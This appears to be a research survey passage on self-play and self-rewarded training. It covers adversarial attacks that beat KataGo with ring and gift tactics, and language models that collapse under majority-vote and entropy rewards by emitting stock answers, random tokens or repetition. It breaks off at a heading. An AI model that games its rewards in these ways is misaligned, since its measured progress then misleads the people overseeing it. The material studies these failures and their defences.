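One way to keep self-play from going in circles is to train against a collection of players instead of only the latest one. In a method that Balduzzi and colleagues describe, the system records how every player does against every other and finds a mixture of players that no single member of the collection beats on average (a Nash equilibrium). It then trains a new player against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with rock, the first new player is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is all paper, so the next new player is scissors. Once the collection holds all three, the best mixture uses each a third of the time. No player beats that mixture on average, so training stops instead of repeating the cycle.

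Balduzzi and colleagues tested several versions of this idea on two games with strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, two players each spread ten coins over three areas, and whoever has more coins in the most areas wins. The final player from ordinary self-play did worst. But when the researchers evaluated all the players that self-play had produced as a group, the group slightly outperformed two of the three other methods in Blotto, though it still came last in the second game. In Blotto, then, much of self-play's disadvantage came from discarding its earlier players.

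AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a large-scale version of this approach in 2019. Its training league kept frozen copies of past players and included others trained to find weaknesses in the main ones. A league takes more computing than simple self-play, and it can't protect against a style that none of its members has discovered. For example, in a league with only rock and paper, paper would look like the best possible player because no member plays scissors.

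How much this matters depends on how cyclic a game is at high levels of play. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) is the usual reference for an optimistic answer. Wang, Gleave and colleagues summarise that answer in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) as the claim that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases. If so, cycles should affect beginners and mostly disappear among superhuman programs.

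### An attacker that amateurs can beat

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest openly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. Before each move, it searches a tree of possible continuations, and the size of this search is measured in visits. They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

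Researchers trained a separate program solely to beat KataGo. KataGo stayed frozen, and the attacker learned only from its own moves in games between the two. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it couldn't access the network's parameters. It would have had little to learn from if it lost every game, so training began against early versions of KataGo that didn't search. The researchers introduced later versions and then more search as the attacker's win rate rose.

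The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while it was ahead under the computer-Go scoring rules that KataGo had trained with. Wang and colleagues fixed this by restricting when KataGo could pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the repaired program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. It also worked against the unrepaired program, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a lost game and often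 fell only one move before the capture.

The attacking program is a poor Go player. It loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, a superhuman program that beats those same amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the technique from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. The weakness extends beyond KataGo, since the attacking program, without further training, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

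KataGo's training rewarded it only for success against itself, which left a large weakness that it did not exploit in self-play. More accurate scoring could not have prevented this, because the rules already scored every training game correctly. KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents never fell, so this was not a collapse.

### Repairs that hold until the next attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. This worked against the existing attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version of KataGo using only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

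In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was training on more of these positions, which they tested by attacking later versions of KataGo. For the second, they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other in alternation for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, and trained that program from scratch by self-play. The table gives results for attackers trained or retrained against each program. The figure for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits is from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the study.

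| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

(Different attackers produced these figures, so the rise from 27% to 56% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse between December and May.)

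The arms race between KataGo and its attackers shows the pattern most clearly. With at least 16 visits per move, each new version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had already faced. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the final version, then won 81% of games against that version at 512 visits. It still used a ring, in a shape a person would find no harder to handle than the earlier ones. The defence had some value, since the same attacker won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack on the December 2023 version, which they call the gift attack. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits.

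Despite its strength, KataGo misjudges large rings of stones, which people easily learn to judge. Its developer had suggested that this happens because convolutional networks judge groups of stones locally, but the transformer's defeat counts against this. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is the likely remaining cause. A player whose only opponent has the same strength and the same way of judging positions can settle into what they call a local equilibrium. If neither side knows how to attack a ring, neither loses by misjudging one, and training stops covering that part of the game. This is an argument by elimination, and they acknowledge that the fault could lie with deep learning more generally. Training the same network in a league and attacking the result would be a more direct test, but they leave such methods to future work.

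Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues note. Later work has extended the search for weaknesses without settling this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, presents MADRID, a faster method that doesn't need to train an attacker to find situations a trained player handles badly. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an attack that removes legal moves in small games. The attack did somewhat more damage when both players were learning through self-play (−0.975) than when the opponent was fixed (−0.841). Because the attack interferes with the game itself, this result is only loosely relevant to programs like KataGo, which lost under the normal rules.

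### SPIRAL: language models at the card table

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on games and measures whether they get better at mathematics and science questions. The games are noughts and crosses, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck. One model plays both sides under different prompts, writing out its reasoning before each move. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0. Training runs for 400 steps of 128 samples each.

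The update can't use GRPO's comparison between several answers to one question, because two games soon reach different positions. Liu and colleagues instead keep a running average of the reward for each role in each game and subtract it:

average ← 0.95 × average + 0.05 × reward

advantage = reward − average

Suppose that the player who moves first in noughts and crosses averages +0.3, so the second player averages -0.3. Subtracting each role's average from its rewards makes a win count as +0.7 for the first player and +1.3 for the second. Without the subtraction, both wins would count as +1, and every move by the first player would get an extra 0.3 that had nothing to do with how good it was. Over enough games these extras cancel out, but in a batch of 128 they add noise. Subtracting a single average for both roles wouldn't help, because the two players' rewards always sum to zero and that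 average would stay near zero.

When Liu and colleagues removed the role averages, the model stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to a bare move such as "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. (Different passages of the paper put the breakdown at around 100, 150 or 200 steps.) The rules scored every game correctly, but the model collapsed because of how the update used those scores. Average reward could not have revealed the collapse, since it is always zero in these games.

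Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training against an opponent that moved at random led to collapse. When the opponents were two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the trained model improved at first and then levelled off, and it gained less on the reasoning tests than models trained by self-play.

| Training step | Win rate against Gemini, after training against it | Self-play model's win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
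|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu and colleagues interpret the rise to 62.5% as exploitation of a fixed opponent, and the steady 50–52% as a sign that the challenge keeps pace with the learner. The win rates alone don't establish either interpretation. A player that was simply learning the games would also start to beat Gemini. If the self-play model beat its predecessor 51.6% of the time in each of 24 successive intervals, Elo's formula would give it about an 83% win rate against the starting model, but in a cyclic game the same record could amount to no progress. The reasoning tests are better evidence because they are scored independently of the games.

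Those tests show clear gains. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics. For the imitation column, Liu and colleagues trained the same models to copy 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
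| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, gained between 8.0 and 10.5 points, while the two that had already been through further training gained 2.0 and 1.4. Some of the larger gains may come from learning to work through a question and answer it properly, which other training also teaches. The game results fit this explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the self-play model won an average of 59.5% of matches across six games, compared with 18.7% for the base model, but an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 57.6%. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model to 43.4 on the reasoning tests, only 1.1 points below the result with all three games, so variety in the games contributed little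 to that score.

Liu and colleagues report that SPIRAL's gains began to level off in longer runs. They saw no significant reward exploitation, but they expect a greater risk of it in more complex environments. They also acknowledge that SPIRAL depends on well-designed games instead of human-written problems.

That dependence limits what any of these experiments can show about open-ended tasks. People chose Go and Kuhn poker in advance as worth playing, but a proposer chooses its own tasks, and no rule guarantees that they are worth solving. Experiments with games can't show how often a proposer would choose badly, because the players can't change the game.

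Failures in games carry over to open-ended tasks more readily than successes do. KataGo had a weakness despite perfect scoring in a game with fixed rules, so a model that answers self-written tasks correctly may still have similar blind spots. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be even harder outside games. AlphaZero's progress is weaker evidence for proposer-solver training, because a stronger Go opponent is always a harder test of Go, whereas a self-written task can become harder without teaching the solver anything useful.

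## Experiments in which the model's own agreement or judgement is the reward

The rules of Go score every game correctly, whatever the players think of their positions. Many researchers have trained language models without such an outside check, usually by majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the model's most common one. Early results are often as good as those from training on known answers, but problems appear later in training.

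### Early gains, then a fall

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority voting to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics. At each step the model answered 16 problems 32 times each. For comparison, they ran the same training with the correct answers supplied and tested both versions on competition problems that neither had trained on.

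The experiments used three training sets. On two of them, 12,000 problems from the MATH collection and 919 from old AIME papers, majority voting reached about the same peak accuracy as training with correct answers. On the hardest set, 17,398 problems from the DAPO project, accuracy with majority voting at first rose as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of what training with correct answers eventually achieved, and then fell sharply, while the run with correct answers kept improving. Majority voting on MATH also collapsed once training went beyond two passes through the data. Still, peak accuracy was roughly double the starting accuracy on all three sets.

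He and colleagues found the same curve with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 DAPO problems. The majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. To rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, they tuned the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the penalty for diverging from the reference model and the number of answers per question, for five different intrinsic rewards. Performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stabilising choices still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

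Other groups report similar failures. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a collapse under plain majority voting. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards confident next-token predictions. Both failed when used to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on science questions and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, majority voting stayed stable, but self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps.

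He and colleagues conclude that all intrinsic methods eventually collapse and differ only in when. That goes a little beyond their data. The Qwen2.5-Math run stayed stable, and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, more than 80% of the rewards still matched the true ones when training stopped. Either model might have collapsed later, but nobody has shown that it would. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, published in October 2026, says it is still unsettled under what conditions training without known answers works.

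### What the models learned to write

When Shafayat and colleagues read the model's outputs after the collapse, they found essentially random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Majority voting gives the maximum reward to a model that always gives the same answer, because every answer matches the majority. The reward and the model's distance from its starting point both jumped when accuracy fell.

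The model gives the same stock answer to more and more questions, which helps explain why accuracy can fall far below what He and colleagues' theorem predicts.

Other intrinsic rewards have other shortcuts. He and colleagues compared five on the same model and data:

| Reward | What raises it | How training went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Agreement among final answers | Slow decline |
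| Self-certainty | Next-token predictions far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole text | Very short answers |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty per token | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability per token | Repetition |

The last three failures follow from how the rewards are calculated. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer scores 0.35 and a hundred-token answer scores 0.00003, so the model gets a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but creates one to add predictable text. For example, adding a hundred repeated tokens at 0.99 to a hundred tokens at 0.9 raises the geometric average from 0.9 to 0.94. As He and colleagues note, dividing by length would probably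 fix the first problem, but their results for the averaged rewards show that repetition may replace it.

### Where the early gains come from

Accuracy rises early in training partly because the majority is usually right, but He and colleagues have evidence that this isn't the only reason.

They trained the model on 25 MATH problems, one at a time, with the trajectory-level entropy reward. The model's top answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

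They then picked 32 problems on which the most common of 64 answers was wrong and had over 40% of the votes. After 100 steps of majority voting on these problems, the voted label was wrong every time. The model's scores on two competition benchmarks still went up, and this can't be because it learned the right answers to those 32 problems. He and colleagues suggest that greater confidence carries over to other problems where the model's preferred answer happens to be right, and they cite earlier work that credits early gains to learning the expected output format.

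In a smaller test, they trained the model on six problems where the most rewarded answer was usually wrong, and its answers to two unseen problems went from wrong to right. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same two problems had flipped to right in the one-at-a-time experiment, so the model was already close to solving them.

Since training on wrong labels can raise benchmark scores, an early gain doesn't show that the labels were good.

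### Why a small set of problems is safer

The same majority-vote reward stays stable when the training set is small enough. He and colleagues trained on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 questions each. Runs with 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while runs with 512 or more ended in reward exploitation. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three random seeds, none of the 32-problem runs collapsed and all of the 512-problem runs did.

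Their explanation is that the model overfits to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the 32-problem model had moved only 0.057 from its starting point in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the 512-problem model about twice as far. A factor of two seems small for such a large difference in outcome. A conjecture by Shafayat and colleagues may account for more of it. In 600 steps the model sees each of the 32 problems 600 times, and its answers to each soon become unanimous. Unanimous answers give no training signal, so training stops before the model finds a stock answer. With a large set, there are always fresh problems on which the answers still disagree, and one way to make them agree is to give the same stock answer to every problem.

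This makes majority voting usable for test-time training, in which a model trains on the questions it is about to answer, without seeing their answers. He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of one AMC competition. Accuracy rose and stayed up, and it also improved on AIME problems. Self-play is the opposite case, because its proposer keeps supplying new questions.

### Three ways to delay the collapse

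Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies on the DAPO problems.

The simplest remedy was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a held-out 1% of the problems, about 174, whose answers were known. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. This reintroduces verified answers, but only a few, and the model never trains on them.

They also kept the untrained model's voted labels fixed, which made training much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as constantly updating the labels. Giving every question the same stock answer no longer earns a high reward, because the labels differ from question to question and can't change to match it, though any wrong labels stay wrong. He and colleagues' extreme test also fixed the rewards and still collapsed, but it reused a single batch of answers, while here the model kept producing new ones.

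Finally, they kept only the easiest third of the problems, measuring difficulty either by accuracy or by how often the answers agreed, the second of which needs no answer key. The model trained for three passes without collapsing and came close to the result of training with correct answers on the full set. The three passes took about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as training on the full set took to reach its peak.

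Majority voting stayed a reliable reward for longer when the problems were easy, but self-play usually trains the proposer by rewarding it for hard ones.

### Collapse as a measuring tool

Since models collapse at different times, He and colleagues propose measuring when each one collapses. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards match the true ones. A later collapse should mean that the model's confidence was a better guide to correctness at the start, so ordinary RLVR should help it more.

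He and colleagues tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The models that collapsed later did gain more on AIME 2024 from RLVR with correct answers. The researchers call the correlation strong and say the timing of collapse predicts the gain at least as well as a common alternative, the gap between a model's success rate with 256 attempts and with one. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, measuring its timing in all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the RLVR runs.

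There are only seven models, and they fall into two clusters. Under the fast settings, three collapsed between steps 14 and 22 and four between steps 112 and 195. A strong correlation could come almost entirely from the difference between the clusters, and would then be little help in choosing between two similar models. He and colleagues also say the measurement needs no known answers, but this seems to contradict their definition, since comparing rewards with the true ones requires an answer key. Perhaps a jump in agreement or a drop in entropy could be used instead, but that would be a different measure.

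### Asking the model to check its answers

Agreement is a crude signal when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tried a more direct method on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The model wrote a solution, then judged in response to a second prompt whether the solution was correct, and its verdict was the reward. They used 4,000 puzzles for training and 1,000 for testing.

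This worked much better than the trajectory-level entropy reward, with both a 1.7- and a 4-billion-parameter model. The verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, apparently because the solver was finding wrong answers that passed the check. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of truly correct solutions rose throughout. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model rose from above 60% accuracy to above 80% with either of two checking prompts, while the base model succeeded with only one.

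He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, because it relies on checking being easier than solving. The model still gives the verdict, though, and after the recovery its accuracy settled only somewhere above 50%. Countdown is also about the easiest case, since a few lines of code can check a solution exactly. The result suggests that self-checking can keep working where checking is trivial, but it is little evidence about long proofs or essays, where a wrong answer can be hard to spot.

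### R-Zero: a proposer that looks for disagreement

In the experiments so far, people wrote the problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let a model write them. They start with two copies of one language model, make one the proposer and the other the solver, and train them in turn. The solver's majority vote supplies the answer key. The proposer's reward, as *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) writes it out, is

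1 − 2 × |p − ½|

where p is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one. If all eight of eight answers agree, the proposer gets 0. If six agree it gets 0.5, and if four agree it gets the maximum of 1.

This formula doesn't use the proposer's own answer, so the proposer can't gain by claiming a false one. But p measures agreement, and the proposer earns 1 whenever agreement is 50%, whatever the cause. The solver may know the method but make mistakes half the time, which makes the question useful practice. Half of its answers may share the same mistake. Or the question may have two readings that each account for half of the answers.

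The formula also rewards the proposer for questions on which the majority vote is unreliable. When the answers split evenly between a right one and a wrong one, the majority label is equally likely to be either. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder questions to keep agreement near 50%, so the labels will probably get worse with each iteration unless the solver's judgement improves faster than the questions get harder. Majority voting on a fixed set of problems doesn't create this pressure towards harder questions.

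The reported gains are still sizeable. Huang and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 points on general reasoning. Three iterations raised the 8-billion-parameter version's general reasoning score by 3.81 points.

In two later papers, researchers re-ran R-Zero as a baseline for their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it well. In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero peaked at the second iteration and then declined. They train their own solver for 15 steps per iteration, a setting they seem to have taken from R-Zero. If so, R-Zero peaked at about 30 steps, far earlier than the 400 to 600 steps in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. The models and batch sizes differ, but the gap is what one would expect if a proposer that seeks out disagreement speeds up the decline.

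The other re-run, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, found side effects. R-Zero raised Qwen3-8B-Base on AIME 2024 from 10.4 to 14.9, but its score for following instructions to the letter fell from 43.1 to 37.6. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all seven measures fell. Chu and colleagues' re-run contradicts part of this, since there R-Zero improved the same Qwen model's instruction-following. Implementation details evidently matter a lot at this scale. (One proposed repair, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), gives the proposer human-written examples.)

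### G-Zero: learning from hints

Majority voting only works when answers can match exactly, which rules out essays and advice. G-Zero, which shares its first author with R-Zero, replaces the vote with hints. The proposer writes a request and a short hint, and the solver answers once without the hint and once with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the solver on the two answers, making the hinted one more probable relative to the unhinted one.

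The proposer's reward measures how much the hint changes the solver's opinion of its first answer:

δ = average over tokens of (log-probability without the hint − log-probability with it)

If the first answer's tokens have an average probability of 0.8 without the hint and 0.6 with it, δ is log(0.8 ÷ 0.6), or about 0.29. Long hints and repeated requests reduce the reward. For DPO, the researchers keep only the pairs in the lower half of the δ range, partly because a very large shift may mean that the hint gave away the answer.

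Nothing in this loop checks that the hinted answer is better. A misleading hint also changes the solver's opinion, and the proposer still earns δ for it. Huang and colleagues prove a performance guarantee, but it assumes that the filter leaves few wrongly ordered pairs, or at least that the errors are not concentrated in areas the data barely covers. The guarantee also covers only the best round up to the last, so a run that improves and then declines would still satisfy the theorem.

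The experiments cover two rounds. The average over seven measures rose from 33.95 to 34.96 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base, and from 42.77 to 43.08 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the Qwen measures, AIME 2024 and the chat score, fell in the second round. Typical values of δ rose between rounds, which Huang and colleagues interpret as the proposer keeping up with a stronger solver. Exploitation would also raise this intrinsic reward, and two rounds are too few to tell which explanation is right. When Chu and colleagues re-ran G-Zero for longer, it too declined after the second iteration.

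### J-Zero: training the judge as well

J-Zero has the strongest claim to sustained progress without a rule-based verifier. It adds a third model, a judge that scores the solver's answers. The solver trains to raise the score and the proposer to lower it. A fixed judge would eventually stop telling good answers from better ones, so Chu and colleagues train the judge too, on pairs of answers whose order they assume from how the loop produced them:

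- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering.
- An answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat the solver's answer in one go.

The judge's own scores are not used to make these labels, which removes one way its errors could reinforce themselves. The assumptions behind the labels can still be wrong, so Chu and colleagues checked them by asking Claude Opus 4.8 which answer in each pair was better. In the first iteration, Claude preferred the solver's answer to the proposer's in 87.9% of the first kind of pair, but preferred the assembled answer in only 21.1% of the second. The judge trains on equal numbers of both, so Claude agreed with about 55% of the labels in that iteration. From the fourth iteration on, Claude preferred the assembled answer in most pairs of the second kind, and the share later reached 70–80%.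 Its preference for the solver's answer in the first kind fell to about 66%.

Over ten iterations, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 44.9 to 54.4 on benchmarks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones, without a decline. With the judge frozen, scores levelled off after three iterations, at 52.7 and 16.4. The judge's accuracy on an independent test of reward models also rose from 92.6% to 94.0%, which is some direct evidence against drift. Most of that gain came on pairs where the worse answer has the more polished style.

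Three things weaken the claim, however. The judge starts as an off-the-shelf reward model already trained on preferences curated by people and AI systems, and the frozen version alone accounts for about four fifths of the gain on checkable benchmarks and three fifths on the open-ended ones. The gains were also much smaller on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, at 1.9 and 0.4 points. Finally, Chu and colleagues stopped each method once its benchmark average began to drop and reported the best checkpoint before that. This is early stopping against an outside check, the same remedy Shafayat and colleagues used, and it means the published curves could not have shown a collapse.

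Whether ten iterations are enough depends on the unit. They come to 150 solver steps, which sounds short, but each step uses 128 tasks. Counting tasks, including repeats, gives a fairer comparison:

| Run | Tasks the solver had trained on | What happened then |
|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, re-run by Chu and colleagues | About 3,800, if its solver used J-Zero's settings | Peak, then decline |
| Majority voting, Shafayat and colleagues | 6,400–9,600 | Peak, then collapse |
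| J-Zero | 19,200 | Still improving |
| Majority voting with the most stable settings, He and colleagues | About 68,000 | Collapse |

J-Zero therefore lasted much longer than R-Zero and an ordinary majority-vote run. But its run ended well before the point at which carefully tuned majority voting failed, and the tuned run had also looked stable until then. A run four times as long, continued past the first drop in benchmark scores, would test whether training the judge prevents collapse or only postpones it. G-Zero's two rounds are too few to test either possibility.

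## Experiments that switch verification on and off inside the loop

Most of the models that learned from their own agreement eventually got worse, while Absolute Zero, which uses Python to check its tasks and answers, mostly kept improving. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the checks, because the systems also differ in their models, tasks and training settings. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues ran a cleaner test by turning off the checks in a single self-play loop one at a time. They conclude that a strict filter on tasks prevents collapse whatever the reward, and that no reward prevents it without the filter.

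### One loop, three switches

Pu and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base to predict what Python programs print. The training pool started with 32 tasks. At each step, the proposer received 8 prompts and wrote 16 tasks for each. The solver trained on 8 tasks from the pool, answering each one 16 times. Runs lasted up to 700 steps.

The three switches are the solver's reward, the proposer's reward and the data gate. Each reward can be grounded or intrinsic, and the proposer always earns one minus the solver's success rate. When the gate is on, it admits only programs that execute and print the same output on two runs.

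Python complicates the results because the model has already seen a lot of it, outputs can be ambiguous, and the same program can print different things on different runs. Pu and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in a small language of their own. Each program is one expression over two integers, x and y, built from fifteen operators. For example, ITE(GT(x, y), ADD(x, 3), MUL(y, 2)) means "if x is greater than y, give x + 3, otherwise give 2y", so x = 2 and y = 5 give 10. A valid expression always produces exactly one integer. The gate for this task admits an expression only if it produces a value at all 25 points on a small grid of x and y values, which excludes expressions that divide by zero at any of those points.

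The experiments covered seven of the eight possible combinations. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems like those in training. The model started at about 0.14 on the Python task and 0.53 on the twin task.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.67–0.71 | About 0.60 |
| On | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | 0.67–0.71 | About 0.60 |
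| Off | Grounded | Grounded | Below 0.01 | Near 0.53 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Grounded | Below 0.01 | Near 0.53 |
| Off | Grounded | Intrinsic | Below 0.01 | Below 0.53 |
| Off | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Below 0.01 | 0.18 |

(The remaining run had the gate on and mixed rewards, and it ended in the same range on the Python task.)

On the Python task, the gate mattered more than the choice of rewards. Changing the rewards with the gate in place moved final accuracy by at most 0.04, but every run without the gate collapsed, including the one in which the executor scored both roles.

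Qwen went from 0.14 to about 0.7 when trained on agreement among its own answers. If He and colleagues are right that agreement only sharpens preferences the model already has, Qwen's most common answer before training must have been right far more often than a single sampled answer. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, as with other base models.

The twin task gives weaker evidence for the gate. The gated runs beat the starting model by only 0.07, and the test has only 150 problems, so a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.04. The drop to 0.18 is far too large to be sampling noise.

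### Two ways to collapse

With an intrinsic solver reward and no gate, the solver learns to give consistent wrong answers. The gate probably helps by making the majority answer right more often. A competent model's most common answer is usually right on an ordinary short program. But a program that crashes or prints something different each time has no right answer, so any majority among the sixteen answers is wrong. Without the gate, many such programs enter the task pool.

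A model's majority answer can be wrong even when the task is valid. Zhu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Tempo-Zero*, train a model on multiple-choice questions about short videos. Each video is generated by a program that also gives the correct option. In one example, about a shell game, only two of the model's eight answers were right, and the most common answer was wrong. A reward for agreeing with the majority would have pushed the model towards that mistake.

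Pu and colleagues found that, without the gate, a grounded proposer makes an agreement-trained solver collapse faster than an intrinsic one does. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and attribute it to the grounded proposer concentrating training on clean tasks, where the solver's answers converge fastest.

The reward formula suggests a further reason. Suppose the program is round(2.5), which prints 2, and the solver answers 3 in six of its eight attempts and 2 in the others. A grounded proposer gets a reward of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Agreement training then pushes the solver towards 3 instead of correcting the mistake, and once all eight attempts are wrong, the grounded proposer's reward rises to 1. If an intrinsic proposer also gives 3 as the answer, its reward starts at 0.25 and falls to 0, which favours moving on to other tasks.

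The twin task doesn't obviously show the same effect. The lowest score Pu and colleagues report for it, 0.18, comes from the run with an intrinsic proposer.

The ungated Python runs collapsed even when the executor scored the solver, so agreement can't be the cause there. Pu and colleagues attribute the collapse to programs with ambiguous outputs. For example, Python can print the same set of words in a different order each time it starts, and some objects print as a memory address. The executor still records an output and the solver gets a reward for matching it, but the match depends on luck. If the solver never guesses the memory address, its success rate is zero and the proposer gets the maximum reward.

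Random rewards alone should only stall learning, because in Rad and colleagues' equation a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has no systematic effect. A fall from 0.14 to below 0.01 therefore needs an additional cause, perhaps a learned behavior that earned reward on the bad programs but hurt performance on ordinary ones.

This cannot happen in the small language, because an expression there has either one value or, if it divides by zero, none. When there is no value to match, all sixteen answers presumably get the same reward, so the group provides no training signal. That would explain why the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate.

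### A gate that leaks

Real filters are rarely perfect, so Pu and colleagues also tested a gate that always admits valid programs but lets in each invalid one with probability ε. They varied ε on the Python task.

Problems appeared first in the training data. When the leak rate ε rose from 0 to 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement and its accuracy on training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy barely moved, from 0.674 to 0.668. Held-out accuracy was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but fell to 0.004 at 40%.

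Pu and colleagues also tracked a broader average that included easier problems and problems unlike those in training, but it did not reliably reveal this collapse. At a 40% leak rate, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, yet the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average fell below that value only at a 70% leak rate, to 0.305.

The share of bad tasks in the pool depends on both the leak rate and what the proposer writes. At a 5% leak rate, about 5% of the admitted tasks are bad if half of the proposer's programs are invalid, but 31% are bad if nine in ten are invalid. A proposer rewarded for impossible tasks can therefore raise the share of bad tasks even if the leak rate stays low. Pu and colleagues describe a feedback cycle in which bad tasks shift what the proposer writes next.

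They also compare their threshold with Youden's J, which is 1 − ε for the leaking gate and so stays positive even where training collapses. They infer that self-play needs a J well above zero. But Rad and colleagues' theorem is about accepting answers to a fixed question, while a gate accepts tasks, so the theorem doesn't imply that a positive J is enough here.

In a follow-up, Pu and colleagues ran a strict gate for 150 steps and then switched to a 5% leak. The run matched the strict-gate run until step 400. Its accuracy was 0.420 at step 450, compared with 0.674 for the strict gate, and 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686. They conclude that relaxing the gate is harmful even after the model has stabilised.

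This result is hard to reconcile with the main sweep, where a 5% leak from the first step did almost no harm. Leaks that begin later could be worse, but it seems at least as likely that runs with the same settings differ a lot by chance. The results appear to come from one run per setting. A chance difference of 0.2 between runs would make the small differences in the sweep meaningless, though it would not explain a fall from 0.651 to 0.004.

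### Running short of tasks

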